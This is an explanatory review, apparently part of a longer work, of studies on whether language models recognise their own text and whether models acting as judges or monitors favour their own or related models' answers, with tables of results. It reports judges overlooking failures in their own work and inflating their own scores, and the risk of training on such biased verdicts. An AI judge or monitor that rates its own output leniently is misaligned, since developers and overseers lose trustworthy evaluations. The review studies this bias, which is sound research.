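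A model that recognized its own text where good classifiers failed would be more interesting, and the natural place to look for this is among closely related models. The classifier by Modarres and colleagues was right 61% of the time when distinguishing answers by Llama 3.1 8B from those by the 70-billion-parameter version. If Llama 3.1 8B could pick out its own answers 90% of the time, it would be using something the classifier had missed. It might just be better at distinguishing texts in general, so another strong model would have to be tested on the same texts.

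## Language models naming the source of a text

Some recent language models can name the developer whose model wrote a text, without the labeled examples that a trained classifier needs. In a November 2026 preprint, Desai and colleagues tested five of these models. Four of the five had also written some of the texts, so the results show whether a model identifies the source of its own texts better than another strong model does.

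### One text and no list of candidates

The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from the same prompts. The models refused a few prompts, which left 2,542 texts. The median length was about 2,000 words for stories, 900 for news articles and 1,000 for opinion pieces, so most were much longer than the essays in the study by Bai and colleagues.

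The evaluators were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each evaluator read one text at a time and named the developer, model family and version as precisely as it could, quoting its evidence and explaining its choice. It had no tools, examples or list of candidates. Evaluators knew from the prompt that a language model had written the text, but they weren't asked whether they had written it themselves, so a reluctance to claim authorship should matter less here than in the yes-or-no tests.

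| Evaluator | Right developer, all texts | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right developer, texts from the other eight | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

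Three of the evaluators almost always recognized texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a 2025 study, ten models did no better than chance at naming authors, even with a list to choose from. Part of the difference is in the scoring, because that study required the exact model, which the new evaluators still rarely name. Answering "Google" every time would have been right for 14.7% of the texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than that.

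Results for the other eight developers varied widely. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of 92% of the texts by Mistral Large 3, 57% of Moonshot's and 52% of Alibaba's, but only 5% of those by xAI's Grok 4.7 and 2% of MiniMax's.

The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are also high partly because the evaluators named them so often. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right 51% of the time. It must have given that answer for about 580 texts, though Claude models wrote only 299. It was right 39% of the time when it named OpenAI and 79% of the time when it named one of the eight smaller developers. Opus 5.5 and Argon named Anthropic and OpenAI even more often than Fable 5.2 did. An answer of "Anthropic" from one of these models is therefore much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from the 98% score, unless the reader already knows that the text came from one of the three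 large developers.

In their explanations, the evaluators describe each of the three large developers' models in similar terms. GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humor and ends quietly, while Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés and invents named sources for its news articles. The evaluators also cited punctuation. GPT leaves out the comma before the last item in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Reformatting can remove these details, so an evaluator that relied on them might do worse on text copied from a website or word processor.

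### Models mistaken for Claude or GPT

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Fable 5.2 recognized 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 as Moonshot's, but none of those by Kimi K3, the next release.

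Desai and colleagues think the likely cause is distillation, training one model on another's output. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba distilled Claude. A US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. An evaluator may then attribute a model's text to the model whose output it was trained on, as the classifier by Ko and colleagues did.

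The evaluators might also name a famous developer whenever they don't recognize a text. Desai and colleagues conclude that this explains most cases in which the evaluators attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, because the evaluators' explanations mention few of the traits that set Claude apart. The exceptions are Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three evaluators noted the same dry wit in these models' texts as in Claude's, and Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening.

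Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but they cited far fewer Claude-like traits for those texts. The difference in the explanations must therefore come from something other than the verdict, although an evaluator that had already settled on Claude could have made up its reasons afterwards. Desai and colleagues found the same shifts in style with a statistical analysis that didn't depend on the evaluators' explanations, and the classifier by Ko and colleagues had attributed most texts by an earlier GLM version to Claude. These findings support the idea that these models write like Claude, but they don't establish how the models came to do so.

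Timing may also contribute to the errors. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max all came out later. Fable 5.2 recognized 89% of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April, but only 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, released in August. However, recognition did not drop this way for new releases from the three large developers. Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Argon, although both models came out after it. Either these developers' models change style less between versions, or the evaluators have seen enough writing by the earlier models to recognize a new version.

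### Whether being the author helps

If writing a text helped a model identify it, evaluators should do better on their own developer's texts than other evaluators do on the same texts. The table shows how often each evaluator named the right developer, with its own developer in bold.

| Evaluator | Anthropic's texts | OpenAI's texts | Google's texts | DeepSeek's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **99.3%** | 100% | 100% | 40.7% |
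| Claude Opus 5.5 | **95.7%** | 97.7% | 99.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.7% | 100% | **94.7%** | 15.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.2% | **82.7%** | 32.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 31% | 0% | **0%** |

The columns do not show that models recognize their own developer's texts better than other models do. Argon recognized Claude's writing better than Opus 5.5 did, and both Claude models recognized Google's writing better than Argon did. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on OpenAI's texts than the three evaluators from other developers that had high overall scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never identified a DeepSeek text as DeepSeek's.

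These figures include texts by other models from the same developer. A stricter comparison uses only the texts the evaluator itself wrote. Fable 5.2 wrote none of the texts, so it serves only as an outside evaluator here.

| Author of the texts | Placed by the author itself | Placed by Fable 5.2 | Placed by Opus 5.5 | Placed by Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 97.3% | – | 95.9% |
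| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.7% | 100% | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0% |

No author did better on its own texts than any of the outside evaluators in the table. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 62 of the 74 texts it had written, while Argon did so for 71 of them. Opus 5.5 missed only one text by the other Claude models, so it had no general tendency to avoid naming Anthropic.

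Opus 5.5 and Argon each judged both their own texts and the other's, which makes it possible to cancel out differences in the evaluators' overall ability and in how hard each set of texts is. The advantage of authorship is the average score on own texts minus the average score on the other model's texts:

½ × [(83.8 + 86.7) − (95.9 + 98.7)] ≈ −12 percentage points

The same calculation for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gives an advantage of about 6 points, because Sol correctly named the source of only 48.6% of Opus 5.5's texts. But Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. An evaluator that usually names its own developer will do well on its own texts and badly on others', whether or not it recognizes its own writing. Even with this bias, Sol was much less accurate on its own texts than the outside evaluators were.

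A model's default guesses can also lower its score on its own texts. Argon tended to name Anthropic or OpenAI when it was wrong, which would have this effect and would also raise its score on Claude's texts. The result of −12 points therefore doesn't prove that authorship makes recognition harder. It does make a large advantage for the author unlikely, at least for naming the developer of a long text. A small advantage could still exist but not show up where accuracy is already near 100%.

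Desai and colleagues report a similar result from a smaller test in which Opus 5.5 and Sol judged whether stories were machine-written. Both models scored Sol's stories above Opus 5.5's, so the researchers saw little effect of a model recognizing its own writing.

### Why older models are easier to name

The exact model is much harder to name than the developer, but it is easier when the model has been public longer. Three of the 34 models came out before mid-2025: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Command A. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by these three, and Opus 5.5 did so for about half. For the 24 models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one text in 1,792, and Opus 5.5 for none. Fable 5.2's overall score implies that it was right for roughly a quarter of the texts by the seven models released in the second half of 2025.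 When the stronger evaluators missed the exact model, they often named an older one from the same developer.

A straightforward explanation is that later models can learn from text published about earlier ones. After a model's release, people post its answers online, often with its name attached, and discuss its habits, and these pages can end up in later models' pretraining data. An evaluator trained before a model's release has not seen such pages about it, so it can at best match the model's text to an older relative. However, three early models are a small sample, and their writing may be unusually distinctive. Age alone doesn't explain recognition either, since Fable 5.2 recognized Moonshot as the developer more often for Kimi K2.5 than for the older Kimi K2.

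This pattern suggests a test for self-knowledge. Every evaluator is too new to have read much of its own published writing, but a model that had information about its own style from another source, such as post-training, could still name itself correctly. Opus 5.5 named no 2026 model exactly, so it never answered "Claude Opus 5.5" for any of the 74 texts it had written. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never named itself correctly either, and Sol scored 0.1%, which is at most three correct answers across all the texts.

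Opus 5.5 may give an older Claude model's name because it misidentifies itself as that model. Experimenters could check this by telling each evaluator its exact name before the test. But that mistake would not explain why Opus 5.5 attributed 12 of its own texts to other developers.

Models also seem to be better at recognizing people whose writing they have seen more often. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in a forum, but only 2% of those by users with none.

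### The rise in detecting machine-written text

Language models have also quickly become better at telling machine-written text from human writing. Desai and colleagues gave 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model judged who had written the prose and, separately, who had come up with the ideas. Random guessing would be right half the time on either question.

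| Model | Year | Prose | Ideas | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83% on prose. Among the 61 models with a score on a general index of AI capabilities, that score had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of documents for which the model got both answers right. Detection may depend on general ability, but more capable models are also usually newer and have therefore been trained on more machine-written text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated.

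An experiment by n8programs helps separate the two explanations. Without examples, GPT-4 correctly classified 52% of 100 passages, half of them human-written. With four labeled examples of each kind in the prompt, it classified 85% correctly. GPT-4 could therefore detect the difference but didn't know which style belonged to machines. On a harder set of 1,526 passages, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% without examples and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%. With eight examples of each kind, they scored 96.2% and 93.8%, which closed most of the gap. If GPT-5.5's advantage had come mainly from greater ability, more of the gap should have remained. Pangram, the detector company, suggested the research and paid for access to the models.

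An evaluator in a self-recognition test may be in GPT-4's position with regard to its own style.

### Similar ideas in distinguishable styles

Successful attribution may seem to conflict with evidence that language models write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If models from different developers keep giving the same answers, a reader should have trouble telling the models apart.

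Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and there were many less common images but no second large cluster. A weaver appeared in 13.6%. In responses that the original researchers shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it made models look more alike than most other topics would have.

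Schaeffer and colleagues also question how the original study measured similarity. It counted two answers as similar if their embeddings scored at least 0.8 (identical answers would score 1), and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas already scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without a comparable set of human answers, we can't tell whether people's answers would have been more varied.

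A reader could still tell two models apart even if their ideas were very similar. Suppose both models compare time to a river in 80% of their answers, but one puts spaces around its dashes in 90% of its texts and the other in 10%. A reader who knew this could name the right model 90% of the time from the dashes alone. A long text also contains many clues. If each of 25 independent habits is present in 60% of one model's texts and 40% of the other's, a reader could identify the author 60% of the time from one habit, but about 85% of the time from a majority vote over all 25. Real habits are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a 1,000-word article still gives an evaluator far more evidence than a one-sentence metaphor.

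Convergence makes attribution harder when two models have very similar styles, as Kimi K3 and Claude do. In a recognition test, Claude might identify Kimi K3's texts as its own because they match what it has learned about Claude's style. To test whether a model can recognize more than a familiar style, experimenters should therefore include texts by models that others mistake for it.

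## Whether models that act as judges favour their own answers

Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check it against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. The verdicts can determine a model's place in a ranking, and some developers use them as the reward in training. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn that a model trained on biased verdicts about its own work may get better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

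The bias is hard to measure, because a judge that usually picks its own answers may simply have written better ones.

### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70 times. Independent graders prefer the judge's answer in 60 of the same pairs. A judge that always agreed with the graders would also have picked its own answer 60 times, so at most the extra 10 percentage points need another explanation.

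The excess is a net figure, and the pairs behind it might look like this:

| | Graders prefer the judge's answer | Graders prefer the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Judge picks the other answer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge disagreed with the graders 22 times, 16 times in its own favour and 6 times against itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the same subtraction as a formula. If A is the share of pairs the judge's answer deserves to win, U the share of undeserved wins it claims and D the share of deserved wins it claims, then

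bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − D)

Here that is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10. They call U "illegitimate" self-preference and focus on it because a judge's errors against itself can otherwise hide its errors in its own favour.

Careless mistakes can also hide some of the bias. If the judge were wrong in 22% of pairs regardless of who wrote the better answer, about 13 of its 22 mistakes would fall among the 60 pairs where its own answer was better and 9 among the other 40. It would then pick its own answer about 56 times, leaving a gap of 14 points to explain, so the limit of 10 holds only for a judge that makes few such mistakes. However, the sample of 100 pairs is small. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still occur about one time in 20.

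Experimenters should therefore examine the 22 disagreements, because some may be the graders' mistakes. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people agree with each other only 81–82% of the time on MT-Bench, a well-known set of such comparisons. New graders who don't know the first verdicts can check for mistakes. A second judge of similar ability can then read the same pairs. If it also picks the first judge's answers, the two models probably share a standard that differs from the graders', such as a taste for longer answers, and the result can be explained without the first judge favouring itself.

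The judge may also repeat the mistake it made in its own answer, which can distort quality judgments as well as tests of authorship. In a comment on the work of Panickssery and colleagues, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so a judge would approve its own answers more often even without recognizing them. The same would happen if a person answered a question and later judged that answer.

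### Questions with a correct answer

Experimenters can avoid arguments about the graders' taste by using questions whose answers they can check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They ran the programs and compared the other answers with an answer key. They measured how often a judge preferred its own answer when that answer was objectively worse.

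On one set of problems, the 11 judge models favoured their own answers between 40% and 68% of the time, averaging 51%. On another, the rate rose from 52% for Llama 3.2 3B to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 82% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A judge that guessed would pick its own wrong answer 50% of the time. An average of 51% is therefore no evidence that judges favour their own answers, although it shows that they were unreliable on these questions. The rise to 82% is too large to come from guessing, but the judges might still be repeating the mistakes they made when answering. Small and large models are also hard to compare, because a strong model gets the easy questions right and is tested only on the questions it finds hardest, where its judgment is likely to be worst.

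### A baseline without the judge's own answer

Roytburg and colleagues address this problem by asking the judge about another model's failures on the same questions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer by another model.
2. They record the probability with which the judge votes for its own answer.
3. They replace the judge's answer with one by a third model that was also worse than the reference answer, and ask the judge again.
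4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.50 and for other models' wrong answers with probability 0.45, most of the apparent bias comes from difficulty with the question, and only the remaining 0.05 depends on whose answer it is. The researchers applied this baseline to 16 models and nine datasets, recreating the experiments of four earlier studies. The table gives some of the results from this work.

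| Judge | Material | Average probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65% | +23 points | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | 44% | +23 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54% | +20 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 36% | 0 points | 145 |
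| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 19% | −13 points | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47% | −23 points | 104 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. In 44% of the experiments, the excess was zero or negative.

Individual judges differed widely from the average. On the mathematics problems, correcting for the baseline reduced self-preference by 99% on average, but seven of the 11 judges had a negative excess. Each of those seven counted as a reduction of more than 100%, which offset the judges that favoured themselves. Qwen2.5 72B still had 20 of its original 54 points of self-preference, and Qwen models also showed a positive excess on several other datasets. After the correction, larger models in this experiment still tended to be more biased than small ones.

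The method depends on the replacement answer being about as bad as the judge's own. Both lost to the same reference answer, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and separately by using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave consistent results, though with more statistical uncertainty. The first is especially useful because a judge that repeats its earlier mistake should also approve another model's answer containing that mistake. Any remaining excess probably comes from something other than the final answer, such as the way the judge explains its reasoning.

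On tasks without an answer key, other language models supplied the labels. For the news summaries, GPT-5 labelled the inferior ones, using a prompt the researchers had tuned on a small set of human judgments. GPT-4's figures imply that it voted for other models' "inferior" summaries about 70% of the time, so its votes must often have conflicted with GPT-5's labels. The negative result for GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that it didn't favour its own summaries over other machine summaries in this test, but weaker evidence about how often its votes were wrong.

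Chen and colleagues had reported that judges favoured themselves less when they wrote out their reasoning before voting. With the new baseline, the effect was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's votes were about equally uncertain whether or not one of the answers was its own, which they take as further evidence against self-preference as the main cause. However, their measure of uncertainty has the same value for probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so it would show no difference if a judge voted for its own answers with probability 0.7 and for others with probability 0.3.

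### Scoring against a rubric

Rubrics might leave judges less room to favour their own answers, because each criterion requires only a narrow decision. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 judges on two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas, and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests.

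They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as satisfied. Their measure is a ratio:

ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers ÷ average rate for unrelated models' answers

A judge that is equally lenient with every model's answers has a ratio near 1. A ratio of 1.5 means that the judge is 50% more likely to overlook a failure in its own work than in another model's. The table shows the largest judge from each model family, and GPT-5. It also includes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, for which the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference.

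| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so it could reflect a bias in either direction. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1.

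GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a ratio can become very large when the rate in the denominator is tiny. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20. Repeated mistakes could produce this pattern. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it again when judging that program, while easily spotting the different mistakes of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for problem difficulty. But a problem that GPT-5 misreads need not be hard for other models, so this control may not remove the effect of repeated mistakes.

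On HealthBench, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with the panel, and the largest distortion for any judge was 10 points. Differences of that size could change how the best models rank. Both Llama 4 models were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more bias than criteria about accuracy, as did negative criteria, which lower an answer's score when the answer meets them.

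Judges favoured their own answers much more when they compared answers in pairs than when they used rubrics or gave scores directly, though the researchers didn't run GPT-5 or the Claude models in the pairwise comparisons. They suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees a rival's beside it, and found that the bias was related to judges' ability to identify their own outputs. A vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't eliminate it.

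### Answers of equal quality, and whether stronger judges are fairer

Yang and colleagues tested whether judges that evaluate quality more accurately favour their own answers less. They had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval and then judge one another's answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10. The study treated two answers to the same question as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

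Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good answers by other models. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they took pairs of equally good answers by two other models, chose one of those models as the target in advance, and counted how often the judge picked the target's answer both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

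| Judge | Own answer picked in both orders | Target picked in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60% | 42% | +18 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 points |
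| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no less biased, and are sometimes more biased. The table fits this conclusion, with capable models at both ends. Llama 3.2 3B seems perfectly fair only because it was choosing by position, almost never picking the same answer in both orders. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

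Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove the effect of general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can't do that if the target is equally likely to be either answer. A judge that always writes the longest answer and always picks the longer of two would pick its own in 100% of pairs. Between two other models' answers, it would also pick the longer one every time, but that would be the target only half the time, so the baseline would be 50%. The method would then report a bias of 50 points, even though the judge's choices depend only on length. The baseline does remove the effect of inconsistent choices.

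The results may therefore reflect the judges' preferences about quality as much as who wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be biased against its own answers, or it may give more weight than GPT-5 and Gemini do to qualities that its own answers have less of. The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini are also imprecise, differing by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, about twice the difference allowed within a pair. In a check on deliberately difficult pairs, three human experts agreed with the method about whether the two answers were equally good 79.8% of the time. Random scoring errors should mostly cancel out, but a consistent difference in preferences would not.

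Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority choice. Among judges with a substantial bias for or against their own answers, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

### Résumés by people and by models

An employer may use a language model to screen résumés that applicants wrote with a language model's help. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had nine models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. The models then acted as judges, picking the stronger of two summaries for the same candidate.

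The experiment had several controls:

- *Length*: the models had to write 30 to 80 words, which matches the middle half of the human summaries.
- *Position*: the researchers randomized the order of the summaries.
- *Style and content*: a regression adjusted for features such as word count, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé.
- *Human judgment*: 18 people compared samples of the summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

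The judges very strongly preferred their own summaries to human ones. Xu and colleagues measure this preference as the difference between how often a judge chose each, so 82% means it chose its own about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times. Before the regression, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%. After it, the five larger models still did, by 67% to 82%. The three judges compared with human raters consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters had preferred the human ones.

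These controls leave a difference in content. The models had read the whole résumé, and their summaries could mention degrees, languages and awards that the applicant's own summary left out. The judges saw only the summaries, with a prompt asking about relevance, skills and experience, so the machine summaries could give them more relevant information. The researchers addressed this in a second experiment by telling the models only to polish the human summary and to keep every claim the same. Their regression results imply that GPT-4o's gap fell from 82% to 49%, or from about 91 choices in 100 to 74. GPT-4-turbo's fell only from 67% to 63%. Much of GPT-4o's original preference therefore probably came from content, but it still clearly preferred the polished version.

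Even this doesn't establish that the judges favoured *their own* text, because each one compared human summaries only with summaries it had written itself. A judge that preferred any model's summaries to human ones would have produced the same results. To distinguish the two preferences, the judges would also need to compare human summaries with other models' summaries.

The comparisons between models are more informative on this point. The table shows the unadjusted gaps as the share of pairs in which each judge picked the first model's summary.

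| Summaries compared | Judge that wrote the first | Judge that wrote the second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% |

If authorship made no difference and both judges had the same preferences, the two figures in a row would be equal. In the first row, GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's summaries slightly more often than DeepSeek did, so this comparison shows no sign of self-preference. In the other two rows, each author picked its own summaries much more often than Llama did. But Llama picked them close to 50% of the time in both rows, and it may have had little preference between machine-written summaries of any kind.

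After the regression, DeepSeek still favoured its own summaries, with gaps of 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama. GPT-4o still favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and Llama showed little preference. When human ratings were the standard of quality, none of the models had a statistically significant bias, but this is weak evidence of fairness because so few people took part. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o, for example, was 13%, with a confidence interval from −22% to 47%.

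Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each judge had to choose four finalists from ten summaries, five written by people and five it had written itself. Depending on the occupation, its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation included no summaries by other models, so an applicant who used a different model might have gained a similar advantage.

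Two measures reduced the preference for machine text. Telling the judges not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a summary lowered the gap from 79% to 30% for Llama, from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. A majority vote with two very small Llama models lowered all three gaps to between 23% and 30%. The drop from voting doesn't necessarily mean fairer judging, because replacing the small models with coin flips would by itself halve each gap. If the main judge picks its own summary with probability p, the majority agrees with the main judge's choice three times in four when the other two votes are random, so the summary wins with probability ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p. For GPT-4o, that would reduce the gap from 82% to 41%.

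### Favour towards related models

A judge might also favour models from its own family, or models that learned from its output. If so, excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking would not be enough to make it fair. Yang and colleagues refer to this bias as "preference leakage". They avoided using GPT or Gemini models as judges in their main experiment because models from those families had scored the answers.

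Pombal and colleagues measured whether judges favour their relatives' answers by substituting those answers for the judge's own in their ratio. For a Gemma 3 27B judge, for example, they counted the smaller Gemma models as relatives and left out the judge's own answers. The results on the checkable benchmarks were similar to those for the judges' own answers. A judge could be more than 50% more likely to overlook a failure if it or a relative had produced the answer. A possible reason is again that the judge repeats the mistake, since models with similar training may misunderstand the same problems.

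A judge's relatives can be hard to identify. Pombal and colleagues define them by family name but note that distillation and shared training data probably make most models related to some degree. Undetected relatives would make a judge look fairer than it is. Suppose a judge overlooks 30% of its own failures, 30% of a relative's and 10% of unrelated models'. Its ratio should be 3. If the relative is one of four models counted as unrelated, the average for that group rises to 15% and the ratio falls to 2. Models such as Kimi K3, which evaluators usually mistake for Claude, could have this effect in a test of a Claude judge.

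Developers also train models to have particular characters, and a judge could favour answers that express its own. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) tested this with stories. The concern was that a model that monitors another may share its values and blind spots. In this experiment, a judge's character mainly changed the standard it applied to everyone's stories, so judges with different trained characters gave different scores to identical stories. Judges favoured stories by their own character or family only slightly, and they were no better at recognizing an author's character when the author belonged to their own family.

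## Experiments on whether recognition causes the favouritism

A judge that labels a text as its own usually prefers it too. For each pair of XSUM news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written its own summary and the strength of its preference for that summary. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.41. Ignoring ties, this means that when two pairs are chosen at random, the one with higher confidence also has the stronger preference about 70% of the time.

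The same correlation was 0.73 for Llama 2, which recognized its XSUM summaries no better than chance. A model's answers about authorship and quality can therefore correlate strongly without the model recognizing its own text.

### Three readings of the correlation

A judge may rate a text more generously because it recognizes the text as its own. The causation may also run the other way, so that the judge claims to have written a text because it rates the text highly. Or a shared cue may cause both. For example, a judge that favours longer texts could choose the longer one whether the question is about authorship or quality.

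The readings predict different results when experimenters change one thing and leave the rest alone:

| Reading | Change only the judge's belief about who wrote the text | Change only how good the judge finds the text | Change only the shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition causes favour | Preference changes | Claims stay the same | – |
| Favour causes claims | Preference stays the same | Claims change | – |
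| A shared cue causes both | Preference stays the same | Claims stay the same | Both change |

Nobody has found a way to change only one of these. Researchers have tried training the judges, disguising texts, attaching labels and telling models that they are other models, but each method also changes something else.

### Training GPT-3.5 to recognize its summaries

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries, with the question "which summary did you write?" and the correct digit as the answer. They used 2, 10 or 500 examples from one news collection and tested the models on 500 other articles from each collection. They then asked the trained models which summary they preferred, a question the training had not included.

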